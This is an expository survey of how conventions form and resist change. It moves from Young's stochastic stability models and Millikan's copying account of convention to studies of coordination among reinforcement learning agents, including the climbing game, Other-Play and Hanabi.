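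Now suppose that two buyers in a row make the mistake:

| Deal | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written (mistake) | Handshake |
| 2 | Written (mistake) | Handshake |
| 3 | Handshake | Written |
| 4 | Handshake | Written |
| 5 and after | Written | Written |

The sellers in deals 3 and 4 each hear about both mistakes, with a probability of 3 in 14 each time. With two written contracts in a sample of four, writing earns 1.00 on average and a handshake 0.50, so both sellers ask for a written contract. The buyers in those deals have heard of at most one of these sellers and still offer a handshake. The buyer in deal 5 hears of both sellers and chooses a written contract. From then on, written contracts can keep turning up in the samples on both sides, and after eight matching deals nobody remembers a handshake.

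This outcome is not certain, since the sellers might have missed one of the mistakes. But after the second mistake, it can happen without any more mistakes, depending on which deals people happen to hear about. The two mistakes also have to come from the same side of the market and fairly close together. If one buyer and one seller err, each side sees only one odd case. If the two buyers err more than eight deals apart, no seller can hear about both.

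### Counting mistakes

Young defines the resistance of a transition as the smallest number of mistakes that can cause it. The transition from handshakes to written contracts has a resistance of 2. The reverse transition has a resistance of 3, because a seller who hears of two handshakes and two written contracts still does better with a written contract.

If agents make mistakes 1 percent of the time, two particular agents both err with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and three with a probability of 1 in a million. If they make mistakes 0.1 percent of the time, the probabilities are 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. As mistakes get rarer, both transitions take longer, but the one that needs three mistakes slows down much more. The population therefore spends a growing share of its time with written contracts, and this share approaches 100 percent as the rate of mistakes approaches zero. A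 convention is stochastically stable if its share of the time does not approach zero as the rate of mistakes does. With more than two conventions, Young adds up the resistances along the routes leading to each one from all the others, and the convention with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

The population rarely switches conventions, and when it does, it switches quickly. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) analyzes Young's model for several small games, including the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to go out together but one prefers the ballet and the other football. The players keep to one outing for a long time, then to the other, and spend negligible time in between.

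The better practice won in the contract example, but it doesn't always win. Bokrantz gives a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 4 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, and when one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting stag is better than hunting hare only if more than two thirds of the others hunt stag. With samples of four, two mistakes are enough to move the population from stag to hare, but moving it back takes three. So hare is stochastically stable, although everyone would get twice as much if they all hunted stag.

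In symmetric two-option games like these, the model selects the option that is better when the partner is equally likely to choose either. Game theorists call this option risk-dominant. A new practice is risk-dominant if its break-even share is below one half. Other learning rules can give other results. According to *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023), Robson and Vega-Redondo showed in 1996 that the efficient outcome prevails when randomly matched players imitate whoever did best.

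In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) reached much the same conclusion about risk dominance from a simpler model, published in the same journal in the same month. Their agents have no record to sample. The practice that is currently more successful gains users, and in every period some agents may switch at random, which they call mutation. Because mistakes cannot accumulate in a record over several periods, a large enough group has to deviate at about the same time. In the helmet-style example with 24 randomly paired agents, eight simultaneous mistakes would tip the population from the old practice to the new one if everyone then chose a best reply, while tipping it back would take 17.

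In both models a lone deviator fails because the others treat him as one case among many. A small change in how they learn can alter this result. Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens in which an agent may draw the same past play more than once, like someone who hears one story from two friends and takes it for two. A seller could then count one buyer's mistake twice, and a single mistake could overturn either convention. Both conventions are then stochastically stable, and risk dominance no longer determines which one prevails.

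Counting mistakes also assumes that they are equally likely under every convention. If people erred 10 percent of the time under written contracts and 1 percent of the time under handshakes, three mistakes under contracts (1 in 1,000) would be more likely than two under handshakes (1 in 10,000), and handshakes might last longer. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) lets the probability of a mistake depend on how much a person loses by making it, so the difficulty of leaving a convention depends on the size of these losses as well as the number of mistakes needed. This strengthens the original result in the contract example, because a person who deviates alone from written contracts loses 2, compared with 1 for handshakes, and so should deviate less often.

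### How long the long run is

Stochastic stability describes where a population spends its time in the very long run, which may be too long to matter. If each of the 24 agents in the earlier example uses the new practice by mistake 5 percent of the time, at least eight will do so in the same round about once in 72,000 rounds. At 1 percent, this happens about once in 16 billion rounds. With 240 agents, 80 have to err in the same round, which takes more than 10⁴² rounds on average even at 5 percent.

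When mistakes are rarer, it is clearer which convention will eventually win, but the population takes longer to reach it. A large population that mixes at random will almost certainly keep the convention it started with for any period that people could observe. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) likewise concludes that history largely determines what large populations do under uniform matching.

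He also offered a way out, which is that people often deal with only a few neighbours. Suppose that agents stand in a circle, deal only with the two next to them, and revise their choices one at a time in random order. The payoffs are those of the contract example. If one agent starts using written contracts by mistake, half of each neighbour's partners now write, which is more than the one third that makes writing worthwhile. There is a two in three chance that a neighbour revises before the first agent does, in which case that neighbour switches too and the two support each other. Otherwise, the first agent goes back to handshakes. Once a neighbour has switched, and barring new mistakes, agents next to the group keep joining and nobody inside has a reason to leave.

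One person who switches to written contracts can thus convert the whole circle, whatever its size. Someone who goes back to handshakes once everyone uses written contracts does not win over the others, because half of each neighbour's partners still use written contracts.

A worse convention can also spread around the circle. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a single hare hunter among stag hunters gives each neighbour one partner who hunts hare. The neighbour's average payoff is 2.5 from hunting hare and 2 from hunting stag, so hare hunting spreads. Local interaction speeds up the change to the risk-dominant option, whether or not people prefer it.

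On more complicated networks, one deviator is usually not enough, but a small group may be. Young, in his later paper on social innovation, studies agents whose mistakes depend on their cost. If an agent would earn *U*(new) from the new practice and *U*(old) from the old one, given what its neighbours are doing, it chooses the new practice with probability

e^(β*U*(new)) / [e^(β*U*(new)) + e^(β*U*(old))],

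where β measures how closely the agent follows its payoffs. With β = 1 and four neighbours who all keep to the old practice, this gives 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8 percent. Such an agent tries the new practice roughly once in 55 revisions.

Young calls a group autonomous if it would settle on the new practice even if everyone outside it kept to the old one. On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, a large enough block of agents has most of its contacts inside the block, because its area grows faster than its edge. A square block *m* agents wide is autonomous if the new practice's payoff exceeds the old one's by a proportion greater than 2/(*m* − 1). A block of 16 agents is therefore enough if the new payoff is double the old one, but 484 are needed if it is only 10 percent higher.

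Groups of this kind can change surprisingly fast. In Young's simulations with β = 1 and a doubled payoff, the new practice reached 99 percent of a grid in fewer than 25 periods, with each agent revising about once per period. An agent surrounded by the old practice would take more than twice as long, on average, to try the new one. Most agents don't have to switch alone, because someone nearby has already switched. When the gain is small, the same process takes many thousands of periods.

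The shape of a network affects how quickly a new practice spreads, even when almost everyone has the same number of contacts. Young compares two networks in which every agent except a central hub has four contacts. In one, the contacts branch out like a tree, and the waiting time grows without limit as the population grows. In the other, everyone but the hub belongs to a tight group of four, and the new practice takes fewer than 25 periods on average to spread at any population size. The small groups switch early and then lead the hub to switch.

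This answers the objection about waiting times, but only for populations with the right kind of neighbourhoods, and only if people deviate often enough. If β is 2 instead of 1, an agent with four neighbours who follow the old practice tries the new one about once in 3,000 revisions instead of once in 55. If β is very low, agents choose too erratically for 99 percent of them to stay with any one practice. Young finds that change is fast only at intermediate values of β.

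Experience may also make people deviate less. Crawford used data from the minimum-effort and median experiments to estimate how uncertain players were about each other's choices. Their uncertainty was high at the start and fell steadily to zero as they learned to predict one another. The early uncertainty pushed the large groups towards the lowest effort, and they stayed there after it disappeared. If people stop making mistakes as they learn, the others may soon have no deviations left to sample.

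## 1998–2023: Conventions as copied patterns

The agents in Young's model look at a sample of past behaviour and work out which action would pay best. In 1998 the philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that conventions can persist with even less thought than that. She believed that hardly a clause of Lewis's definition had survived its critics. Her paper *Language Conventions Made Simple*, which she reprinted in a 2005 collection, has two conditions in its place:

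1. People reproduce the pattern, which means roughly that they copy it from earlier instances.
2. They do so partly because of the weight of precedent, and not just because the pattern does its job better than the alternatives.

Neither condition mentions what people believe about each other or how many of them conform.

### Copying and precedent

On Millikan's counterfactual test, a second act reproduces a first in some respect if it is modelled on the first and would have differed to match had the first been different in that respect. *Em defesa da linguagem pública* (2015), the Portuguese translation of a 2003 essay by Millikan, gives the example of a child with her mother's blue eyes. The child's eyes are not a reproduction of her mother's, because they got their colour from her genes and would still be blue if jaundice had turned the mother's eyes yellow. A black-and-white photocopier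 reproduces the pattern of light and dark on a page, but not the page's colour, because the copy's colour depends on the paper in the tray.

Amitabha Mukerjee's notes on the 1998 paper, on the website book excerptise, give the example of buttoning a shirt. If buttoning from the top down is efficient, many people may discover this for themselves. They will all button their shirts the same way, but this isn't a convention because nobody copied it.

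People can copy indirectly. Johnny's mother tells him to shake hands when he meets someone, not to kiss both cheeks or rub noses. If she tells him this only because other people shake hands, his handshake is a copy of theirs. People can also copy without noticing. If you stand too close to someone you are talking to, the other person moves, and Millikan, in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, says that you learn to keep the usual distance "to avoid slow circling about". (Later measurements have left it uncertain whether these distances are really conventional.)

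The second condition separates conventions from skills. People can also copy skills from one another, but how a skill is performed depends largely on the task. If everyone forgot a convention, there would be no particular reason for the same pattern to return instead of another. People in some countries eat with forks and in others with chopsticks, and both work. Many conventions, such as a bride throwing her bouquet to the bridesmaids, have no obvious function. Millikan's borderline case is violin technique. Different schools hand down techniques with slightly different musical effects, but overall one school's techniques work about as well as another's.

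### Nuts, bolts and mailbox flags

In a third kind of copying, which Millikan calls counterpart reproduction, people fit their own part of a pattern to the parts that others already play. In her example, Jim makes a nut to fit Jon's bolt, and Jan then makes a bolt to fit Jim's nut. Jan may never have seen Jon's bolt, but she has reproduced its thread. If Jon's thread had been finer, Jim's and Jan's would have been finer too.

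The same thing happens in traditional ballroom dancing, where the two partners hold each other differently. A woman who learns by dancing with experienced men will end up using the same hold as other women, even if she has never watched another woman dance.

Another of Millikan's examples is the American rural mailbox, which has a small flag on the side. Someone with a letter to send puts it in the box and raises the flag. The mail carrier sees the flag, takes the letter and lowers the flag. When Johnny's mother tells him to mail a letter this way, he reproduces the first half of the pattern without needing any theory about what the carrier expects of him, and the carrier supplies the second half.

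Millikan thinks that language depends mostly on copying of this kind. People who believe it is raining say "it's raining" because listeners have often enough responded by believing it too. Listeners believe it because they have often enough learned something true that way. She uses "because" for causes, which need not be reasons anyone has in mind. Millikan accepts the odd consequence that believing what you are told is itself the second half of a convention.

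### Why a bolt of a new gauge fails

Suppose a town uses 100 nuts and 100 bolts, all with the same thread, and a smith replaces one bolt with a finer-threaded one. None of the nuts fits it, because they all have the old thread. This is true even if the other smiths know nothing about him or his plans and he has no view about theirs.

Whether the new fine thread survives depends on which parts people copy. Suppose that parts wear out one at a time in random order, and that each replacement is made to fit a counterpart picked at random, whether or not anyone uses that counterpart. Eventually every thread in the town will descend from a single one of the original 200 parts, with each part equally likely to be that ancestor. The fine thread therefore has a 1 in 200 chance of taking over and otherwise dies out. If people copy only from parts in use, its chance is zero, because nobody uses a bolt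 that fits no nut, and so nobody makes a nut for it.

Millikan's speakers and listeners are closer to the second case because they repeat what has worked with others. Mukerjee's notes quote Millikan's remark that copies of copies may drift, but "the need to fit counterparts retards drift".

The smith could get around the problem by making a fine-threaded bolt and a matching nut. The pair would work whatever the rest of the town used, and other people could copy it. The pair resembles the small groups in Reich's and Young's models, which can start a change because enough of their members' dealings are with each other.

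People, unlike bolts, can also adjust their behaviour. Millikan thinks everyone might learn to drive on one side of the road "solely as a skill" for avoiding oncoming traffic. If randomly paired agents repeat whatever has worked, a lone deviator will probably return to the convention long before the others abandon it, because he fails in every round and they rarely meet him. Lewis reached the same conclusion from what agents expect of each other, but here they need only notice their own successes and failures.

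The counterfactual test needs care when people have many examples to copy. A driver who has seen thousands of cars keep right would still keep right if one of them had been on the left. Her behaviour depends on all those cars together, so Millikan writes of earlier acts in the plural. But a child who learns a word from one parent will probably also learn any mistake that parent makes with it. A lone deviation is therefore most likely to spread where learners have few examples, much as in Young's model when samples are small.

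### When the partner can see the first move

In Millikan's view, a convention needs more conformity when people must act before they can see what their partners are doing. She calls such conventions blind. When a telephone call drops, each person must call back or wait without knowing what the other has decided, so the convention works only if both follow it. Driving is nearly as blind, since drivers can see an oncoming car on a straight road but not around a bend.

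A convention is open if one partner can see what the other has begun. In ballroom dancing, one partner leads and the other follows, so a couple can use any steps they both know, whatever other couples are doing. Other examples are a cyclist's raised arm before a turn and the gestures that guide a driver who is backing up. At a table where everyone knows English and German, "please pass the bread" and "Brot, bitte" both work.

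A lone deviator should have an easier time with an open convention. Suppose, as before, that a match on the old practice pays 1 and a match on the new one pays 2. Everyone knows the old practice, and a share *q* of the population has also learned the new one. One partner makes the first move and the other responds in kind if able. If the leader tries the new practice and gets a blank look, the pair goes back to the old one, and the leader loses a small amount *k* for the wasted attempt. Starting with the old practice always pays 1. Starting with the new one pays 2*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *k*) on average, which is more than 1 when

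*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

If *k* is 0.1, the new practice is worth trying as soon as about 9 percent of people know it, compared with one third in the blind version. If the leader gets no second chance, *k* is 1 and the share rises to one half, which is higher than in the blind version because the old practice still works with everybody. A leader who knows which partners have learned the new practice can use it with them straight away, however few they are.

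The first person to learn a new convention has nobody to use it with. Millikan describes one way around this. Speakers often mean more than they literally say, which the philosopher Paul Grice called implicature. "Could you pass the bread?" is literally a question about ability. Early listeners presumably had to work out that it was a request, but the exchange succeeded, so speakers began to copy the question and listeners the response. Today hardly anyone has to work it out. Metaphors can become ordinary words in the same way. A lone speaker can start a convention this way because listeners can respond fittingly to a phrase they have never heard before.

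### Where Lewis and Millikan disagree

Lewis's definition requires a population whose members regularly conform, and Millikan objects that many conventions have no such population. Handing out cigars when a boy is born is a convention, but it is hard to name a group that regularly does it, other than the people who do it. Likewise, people call the same object a faucet, a tap or a spigot, but there is no group in which everybody regularly uses all three words.

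Millikan knows that Lewis has an answer about words, which is that when people call something a faucet, it regularly is one. But people also lie, joke, use metaphors and talk to themselves. *Millikan, meaning and minimalism* adds that listeners often fail to complete the pattern because they don't believe what they are told or don't do as they are told. Millikan thinks an open convention can survive even if people break it off more often than they complete it, as long as the occasional success is valuable enough. She compares this to B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which animals kept up a behaviour that paid off only rarely and at random.

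She also criticises how Lewis finds regularity in conventions where people do different things. He describes the telephone convention as a single rule for everyone, which is to call back if you made the call and otherwise wait. By that standard, she points out, an executioner and his victim are also doing the same thing, since both follow the rule "if you are the executioner, cut off the head, and if you are the victim, offer yours".

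A convention also doesn't have to be a rule that people ought to follow. Millikan says that after any move in chess, a player could quit and "start playing dolls with the pieces". Etiquette or the tournament's rules might forbid this, but the rules of chess only describe what counts as continuing to play. In many circles, wearing white for tennis is a convention even though nobody minds if you don't. Millikan accepts that people often punish those who depart from conventions but, like Lewis, denies that punishment is what makes something a convention.

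The two definitions give different answers in several cases:

| Case | Lewis | Millikan |
|---|---|---|
| A few people in a social circle still send thank-you notes | No, because too few conform | Yes, if they are copying earlier notes |
| All drivers keep right, but only as a learned way of avoiding collisions | No, because they lack common knowledge | Yes |
| An isolated people think theirs is the only possible language | No, because they know of no alternative | Yes |
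| People hang wreaths on their doors at Christmas | Not unless they want to match each other | Yes |
| Strangers hit on the same solution separately and come to expect it of each other | Yes | Not until people copy it |

Whether a single act is conventional can depend on its history. If Susan wears black to a funeral because her other clothes are in the wash, she does what the convention requires, but on Millikan's account she isn't following it.

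Millikan's answers seem closer to ordinary usage in the first four cases. The last case is less clear. It concerns the kind of focal point that Schelling's students relied on when they had no precedent to copy.

Sweden's change of sides is a harder test for Millikan. If Swedish drivers in 1967 had matched the traffic they knew, they would have stayed on the left. She does count instruction as a way of copying, and Parliament told people to keep right partly because the neighbouring countries did. The drivers were also following a much older pattern of acting on what the authorities announce. But this doesn't explain why it was safe to obey. That depended on what each driver could expect of the others, so Lewis's account explains the switch better. Millikan's simpler account is probably enough for the decades before and after it, when drivers only had to keep doing what worked.

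Computer simulations support her on one point, that a convention can exist without common knowledge, at least in a simple model. Barr (2004) simulated populations of "egocentric" agents, which established and maintained shared symbols without it. He argues that such conventions can arise as a by-product of local interactions between pairs. People may still use common knowledge when they have it.

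### Reading other people's minds

The philosopher Pierre Jacob accepts much of Millikan's account, calling it "a powerful framework" for explaining why people keep reproducing linguistic signs. But in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, he argues that it also needs an account of the psychology involved. Unlike many philosophers, Millikan denies that listeners have to work out what speakers believe and intend. She thinks understanding speech is more like an extended form of perception, in which a listener learns about the rain from a sentence much as she might by looking outside. Jacob rejects this comparison. He also disputes her claims that listeners can interpret conventional signs without representing anything about the speaker's state of mind, and that people can predict each other's behaviour from social conformity.

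In one of Millikan's examples, a raised hand in a meeting may be a vote or a request to speak. She says that it depends on which earlier raised hands this one copies, but the chair cannot see where the gesture came from. Usually the chair needs to know only whether a vote is in progress. If someone raises a hand halfway through the count, though, the chair may have to consider what that person wants.

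Millikan also says that listeners complete a pattern only if they trust the speaker, understand the subject and have compatible interests. Trust sounds like a judgement about the speaker's mind, but it could be a habit that people acquire as a speaker's statements turn out true or false. Jacob's objection seems strong for conversation, where speakers often mean something other than what they literally say. It is weaker for driving or standing at the right distance from others, where trial and error could teach people all they need.

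If Jacob is right, deviating alone is easier in conversation than with nuts and bolts, because listeners can guess what a speaker means. According to Millikan, a small child who says "wed" for "red" is still using the word "red", because that is the word he is copying. His mother works out what he means and hands him the red cup, whereas a bolt that was equally far off would not go into the nut. Such listeners may still leave the convention unchanged, since the mother goes on saying "red" and the child eventually learns to say it too.

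### Copying without coordination

Millikan's two conditions apply to any convention, whether or not it helps people coordinate. She also claims that nearly all conventions of language survive because they sometimes serve a purpose that speakers and listeners share. She allows for a few exceptions. English speakers fill pauses with "uhh", Germans with "also" and Hungarians with "öö", perhaps for no purpose. Swearing is another exception, since people swear at least as much alone as in company.

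Some philosophers who accept Millikan's emphasis on copying think she is wrong about coordination and that her idea of reproduction is needlessly complicated. By 2023 they had proposed a simpler definition. Doing A is conventional in a group if its members widely copy each other in doing A as a way of doing B, when other ways of doing B are just as good and just as easy to find. Wearing black as a way of mourning fits this definition even if no mourner cares about matching the others. Like Millikan's definition, it doesn't require people to know that others conform. But it ties conventions to groups again, so its defenders have to identify the group that has each convention, such as handing out cigars.

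The dispute about coordination matters for how well a convention resists change. A mourner who wears dark blue instead of black may meet some disapproval, but her choice doesn't have to fit anyone else's. If others copy her, the convention can drift towards dark blue one person at a time. If Millikan is right that the need to fit counterparts slows drift, conventions without counterparts should change more easily. Screw threads last longer than most clothing fashions, which is consistent with this, though people also change their clothes for novelty.

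A further difficulty is which features people copy, since every act resembles earlier acts in countless ways. Millikan notes that the convention is to hang a wreath on the door at Christmas, even though the same act could also be described as hanging up something fragrant when relatives visit, or hanging a wreath on a cold Tuesday. She infers that some mechanism, whether it arose by design or by accident, must lead people to pick out the same features. Sugden raised the same problem about learning from precedent, and thought that people need a shared sense of which patterns are natural. Millikan's account requires something similar, but it can be a fact about how people copy rather than a principle they reason from.

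In law, the mechanism sometimes fails. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", which officials use to identify valid law. Matczak (2022), in *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law*, replaces the rule with a chain of official acts, each copying earlier ones. In easy cases, as the review of his paper in Jotwell explains, following a precedent just means doing the same again. In a hard case, two judges may both be trying to follow precedent but disagree about what doing the same would mean. Matczak thinks Millikan's account is a better basis for a theory of law than Lewis's because Lewis's cannot explain why people contest what the law is. A judge who departs from the usual practice can claim to be following it, and if later judges copy the decision, the practice changes.

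### Telling precedent from merit

Millikan's second condition is harder to apply than her first. A convention spreads "partly" because of the weight of precedent, so its merits may also play a part, and watching people follow it doesn't show how much each contributes. She excludes patterns that people adopt because they are intrinsically better at serving their purpose. Keeping right in Sweden today is far better than keeping left, but only because everyone else keeps right. This advantage isn't intrinsic, so keeping right can still be a convention.

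The clearest evidence that precedent sustains conventions comes from those that are worse than an available alternative. If people keep sealing deals with handshakes when they know written contracts would serve them better, merit can't be the reason. Merit and precedent both favour written contracts among people who already use them, so we can't tell from the persistence of that practice alone which is responsible.

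Comparing societies with separate histories can help distinguish the influence of precedent from other reasons for following a practice. Suppose that 100 isolated groups each settle on one of two practices, A and B. If about half choose each, neither has much of an advantage. If 90 choose A, something about the practice or the people favours it. Newcomers to the other ten groups may still keep learning B, in which case precedent in those groups is evidently stronger than whatever favours A. Millikan's condition is mainly about why a pattern continues, which is a separate question from how it arose. Real societies are seldom so isolated, so if they all do the same thing, they may have found the best way or copied it from one place.

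Millikan gives birdsong as an example of something arbitrary but not conventional, because the birds do not depend on precedent for it. Mukerjee thinks the evidence may contradict her. Male cowbirds from North Carolina can learn Texas songs from Texas females, who don't sing them. The males presumably adjust their singing to how the females respond. If so, Millikan chose a poor example, but the cowbirds fit her general account well, since they would be a case of counterpart reproduction in animals that nobody credits with common knowledge.

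*Millikan, meaning and minimalism* raises the more general suspicion that the biological idea of what something was selected for may not extend properly to language. For Millikan, the function of a conventional pattern is whichever of its effects explains why people keep reproducing it. But an expression can have many effects, and it may be impossible to say which of them has kept it in use. Without knowing that, it is hard to judge whether another expression would have done as well, and so whether the expression survives because of precedent or merit. This seems a serious problem for some words, but less so for the mailbox flag, which spares the carrier from opening empty boxes and could do so in any colour.

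## From 1998: Artificial agents trained together

In Millikan's account, a convention needs an earlier example for people to copy, but artificial agents can reach one without such an example. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually favours those that have brought the highest rewards. It also has to explore by sometimes choosing an action other than the one it currently rates highest.

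Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, paired reinforcement learning agents in repeated games where both always get the same reward. In the simplest game, each agent has two actions. Two of the four combinations give a reward of 10 and the other two give nothing, which the agents don't know at the start. The pairs coordinated quickly, and each of the two rewarded combinations emerged in about half of the trials. Neither convention was programmed into the agents. Chance during early exploration favoured one of them, and each agent then learned to adapt to its partner.

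Some of the agents were independent learners, which record only their own actions and rewards. Others were joint-action learners, which also see what their partner did and learn a value for each combination of their own action and the partner's. The extra information made little difference, because a joint-action learner still weights each combination by how often its partner has chosen the partner's action in that combination.

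### The climbing game

In a harder game from the same paper, each agent has three actions. The table gives the reward that both agents receive.

| | A chooses 1 | A chooses 2 | A chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B chooses 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B chooses 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B chooses 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents get the highest reward, 11, only if both choose action 1. If one chooses 1 and the other 2, both lose 30.

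At first the agents act more or less at random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate an agent's average earnings against a partner that chooses each action a third of the time. For B, action 1 earns −6.33, action 2 earns −5.67 and action 3 earns 1.67. A's averages also favour action 3. If A split its other choices evenly between actions 2 and 3, it would have to choose action 1 more than about 61 percent of the time for action 1 to earn B more than action 3. Each agent therefore learns to avoid the best action because the other is exploring. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation.

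B can raise the pair's reward from 5 to 6 by changing to action 2 while A keeps to action 3. A can then raise it to 7 by also changing to action 2. In Claus and Boutilier's runs, the agents reached 7 and stopped there, because an agent that tries action 1 alone brings the reward down to −30.

A single failure can be enough to make an agent stop preferring an action. These agents keep an estimate of what each action is worth and move it part of the way towards every new reward. Suppose an agent has somehow learned the correct value of 11 for action 1, and moves its estimates a tenth of the way towards each reward. One reward of −30 lowers the estimate to 6.9, which is below the 7 it gets from action 2.

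The agents discover the payoff of 11 only if both try action 1 in the same round. If each explores 10 percent of the time and divides its exploring evenly between actions 1 and 3, this happens about once in 400 rounds. In 9 percent of rounds, or 36 times as often, one agent tries action 1 while the other plays action 2. Agents usually explore less as they learn, since otherwise they would never settle, and this raises the ratio of lone attempts to joint ones. If each explores 1 percent of the time, the ratio is almost 400 to 1.

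Ignorance of the better outcome only partly explains why agents stay with a worse one. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two combinations of actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and some mismatches carry a penalty. When the penalty is large enough, the agents almost always settle for 2. Joint-action learners may by then have learned that other combinations are worth 10, but like the players in the minimum-effort experiment, they can't safely switch alone.

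### Optimistic learners

Most of the remedies make agents optimistic about their partners. Claus and Boutilier had each agent rate an action by the best reward it could bring, assuming the partner would choose the matching action. This works badly when two combinations are equally good, because the agents may aim for different ones. A version that also considered how likely the partner was to match reached one of the best combinations every time in the game with penalties. Both versions require agents to see each other's actions.

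Later methods dropped that requirement. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed favouring actions that have often brought their highest reward. This method almost always led to the best combination, even when mismatches were heavily penalised. Matignon and colleagues compared an improved version with other methods, running 500 trials of each. They used both the ordinary climbing game and a noisy one, in which the reward when both agents choose action 2 is 7 only on average.

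| Method | What it assumes | Best outcome, ordinary game | Best outcome, noisy game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all rewards | Nothing about the partner | 16% | Not tested |
| Never lower an estimate after a bad reward | Payoffs are not random | 100% | 7% |
| Learn faster from good rewards than from bad ones | Exploration fades on a suitable schedule | 100% | 82% |
| Weight the highest reward by how often it occurs | The agents repeat a single situation | 100% | 100% |

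An agent that never lowers its estimates can ignore the −30 payoffs that its partner's exploration causes. But in the noisy game, lucky rewards for action 2 also leave its estimate of that action too high. When Matignon and colleagues made every payoff random, even the last method in the table reached the best outcome in only 58 percent of trials.

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies the same idea to neural networks. Its agents reach a payoff of 11 in the climbing game, while agents trained with the ordinary version earn less. These optimistic methods all depend on a partner that shares the agent's interests and is still learning to act on them.

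### Fitting in with an existing group

Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself. This works well for chess and Go because, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium result against any opponent. In a coordination game, such a strategy succeeds only if the partner is playing the same equilibrium.

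Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten agents to drive around a grid. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 separate training runs, two conventions appeared: driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent that drove well in its own group did badly when moved into a group with the other convention.

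They then looked for a way to prepare a newcomer for a group it had never driven with. The newcomer saw 20 observations, two for each of the ten drivers, each a situation and what the driver did in it. It then practised in simulation with an objective that rewarded both good driving and agreement with the observations. After this practice, it did nearly as well as an agent trained with the group. Imitating the observations without the practice was not enough, because they showed which side to drive on but not how to drive.

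The artificial newcomer needs far fewer observations than Lewis's motorist, who had seen thousands of cars on American roads, because it assumes that the group is already playing some equilibrium, and practice leads to only two equilibria. In a second experiment, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. There are 6,840 ways (20 × 19 × 18) to give each landmark its own symbol. Agents from separately trained pairs could not communicate with each other, but a moderate number of observations again brought newcomers close to the performance of agents trained together.

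### Other-Play and Hanabi

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, ask what two designers should do if they build their agents separately and the agents must work together at their first meeting, with no chance to observe each other beforehand. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination.

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers earns 1, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1 with their training partners, but two agents trained separately usually settle on different levers. The nine look alike, so two strangers who each choose one of them at random match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is unique, like the one house on Schelling's map, and two strangers who both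 choose it for that reason earn 0.9.

Other-Play finds such options by randomly relabelling, in each practice game, whatever could be swapped without changing the game. It does this separately for each player, so the third lever for one copy of the agent may be the seventh for the other. The copies therefore cannot rely on "the third lever", and the odd lever is the only one they can both reliably pick.

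The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. Hu and colleagues added it to SAD, then the best self-play method, and to a version of SAD with an extra task of predicting which cards a player can use. They then paired agents from separate training runs:

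| Training method | Partners trained together | Partners trained apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one pair of SAD agents, a hint about the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to the agent that gave it and "play your second card" to the agent that received it. Other-Play removes most such codes while barely reducing the performance of partners trained together. It accounted for only part of the improvement, since the prediction task alone did slightly more. Shuffling colours also doesn't remove every private code. Some agents used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

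Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The test was small, but the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in three.

Other-Play requires all designers to use it and to know which parts of a game are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues prove that it is the best method for a designer whose counterpart also uses it, but their proof doesn't cover a designer who adopts it alone. In the lever game, that designer's agent pulls the 0.9 lever and never matches an agent trained by self-play. Adopting Other-Play alone therefore poses the same problem as adopting any other convention alone.

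Agents trained with different programs can still coordinate. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative memory game, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents of the same version. This supports the usual practice of testing with separate runs of one program, at least for this method and game.

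Another approach is to stop agents from forming private codes. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), an agent at the basic level interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns from a move only what the rules of the game imply. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored 20.52 when trained together and 20.41 when trained apart. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 together and 17.36 apart. Conventions evidently added a few points when partners shared them and lowered scores by about as much when they didn't.

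### Miscoordination among language models

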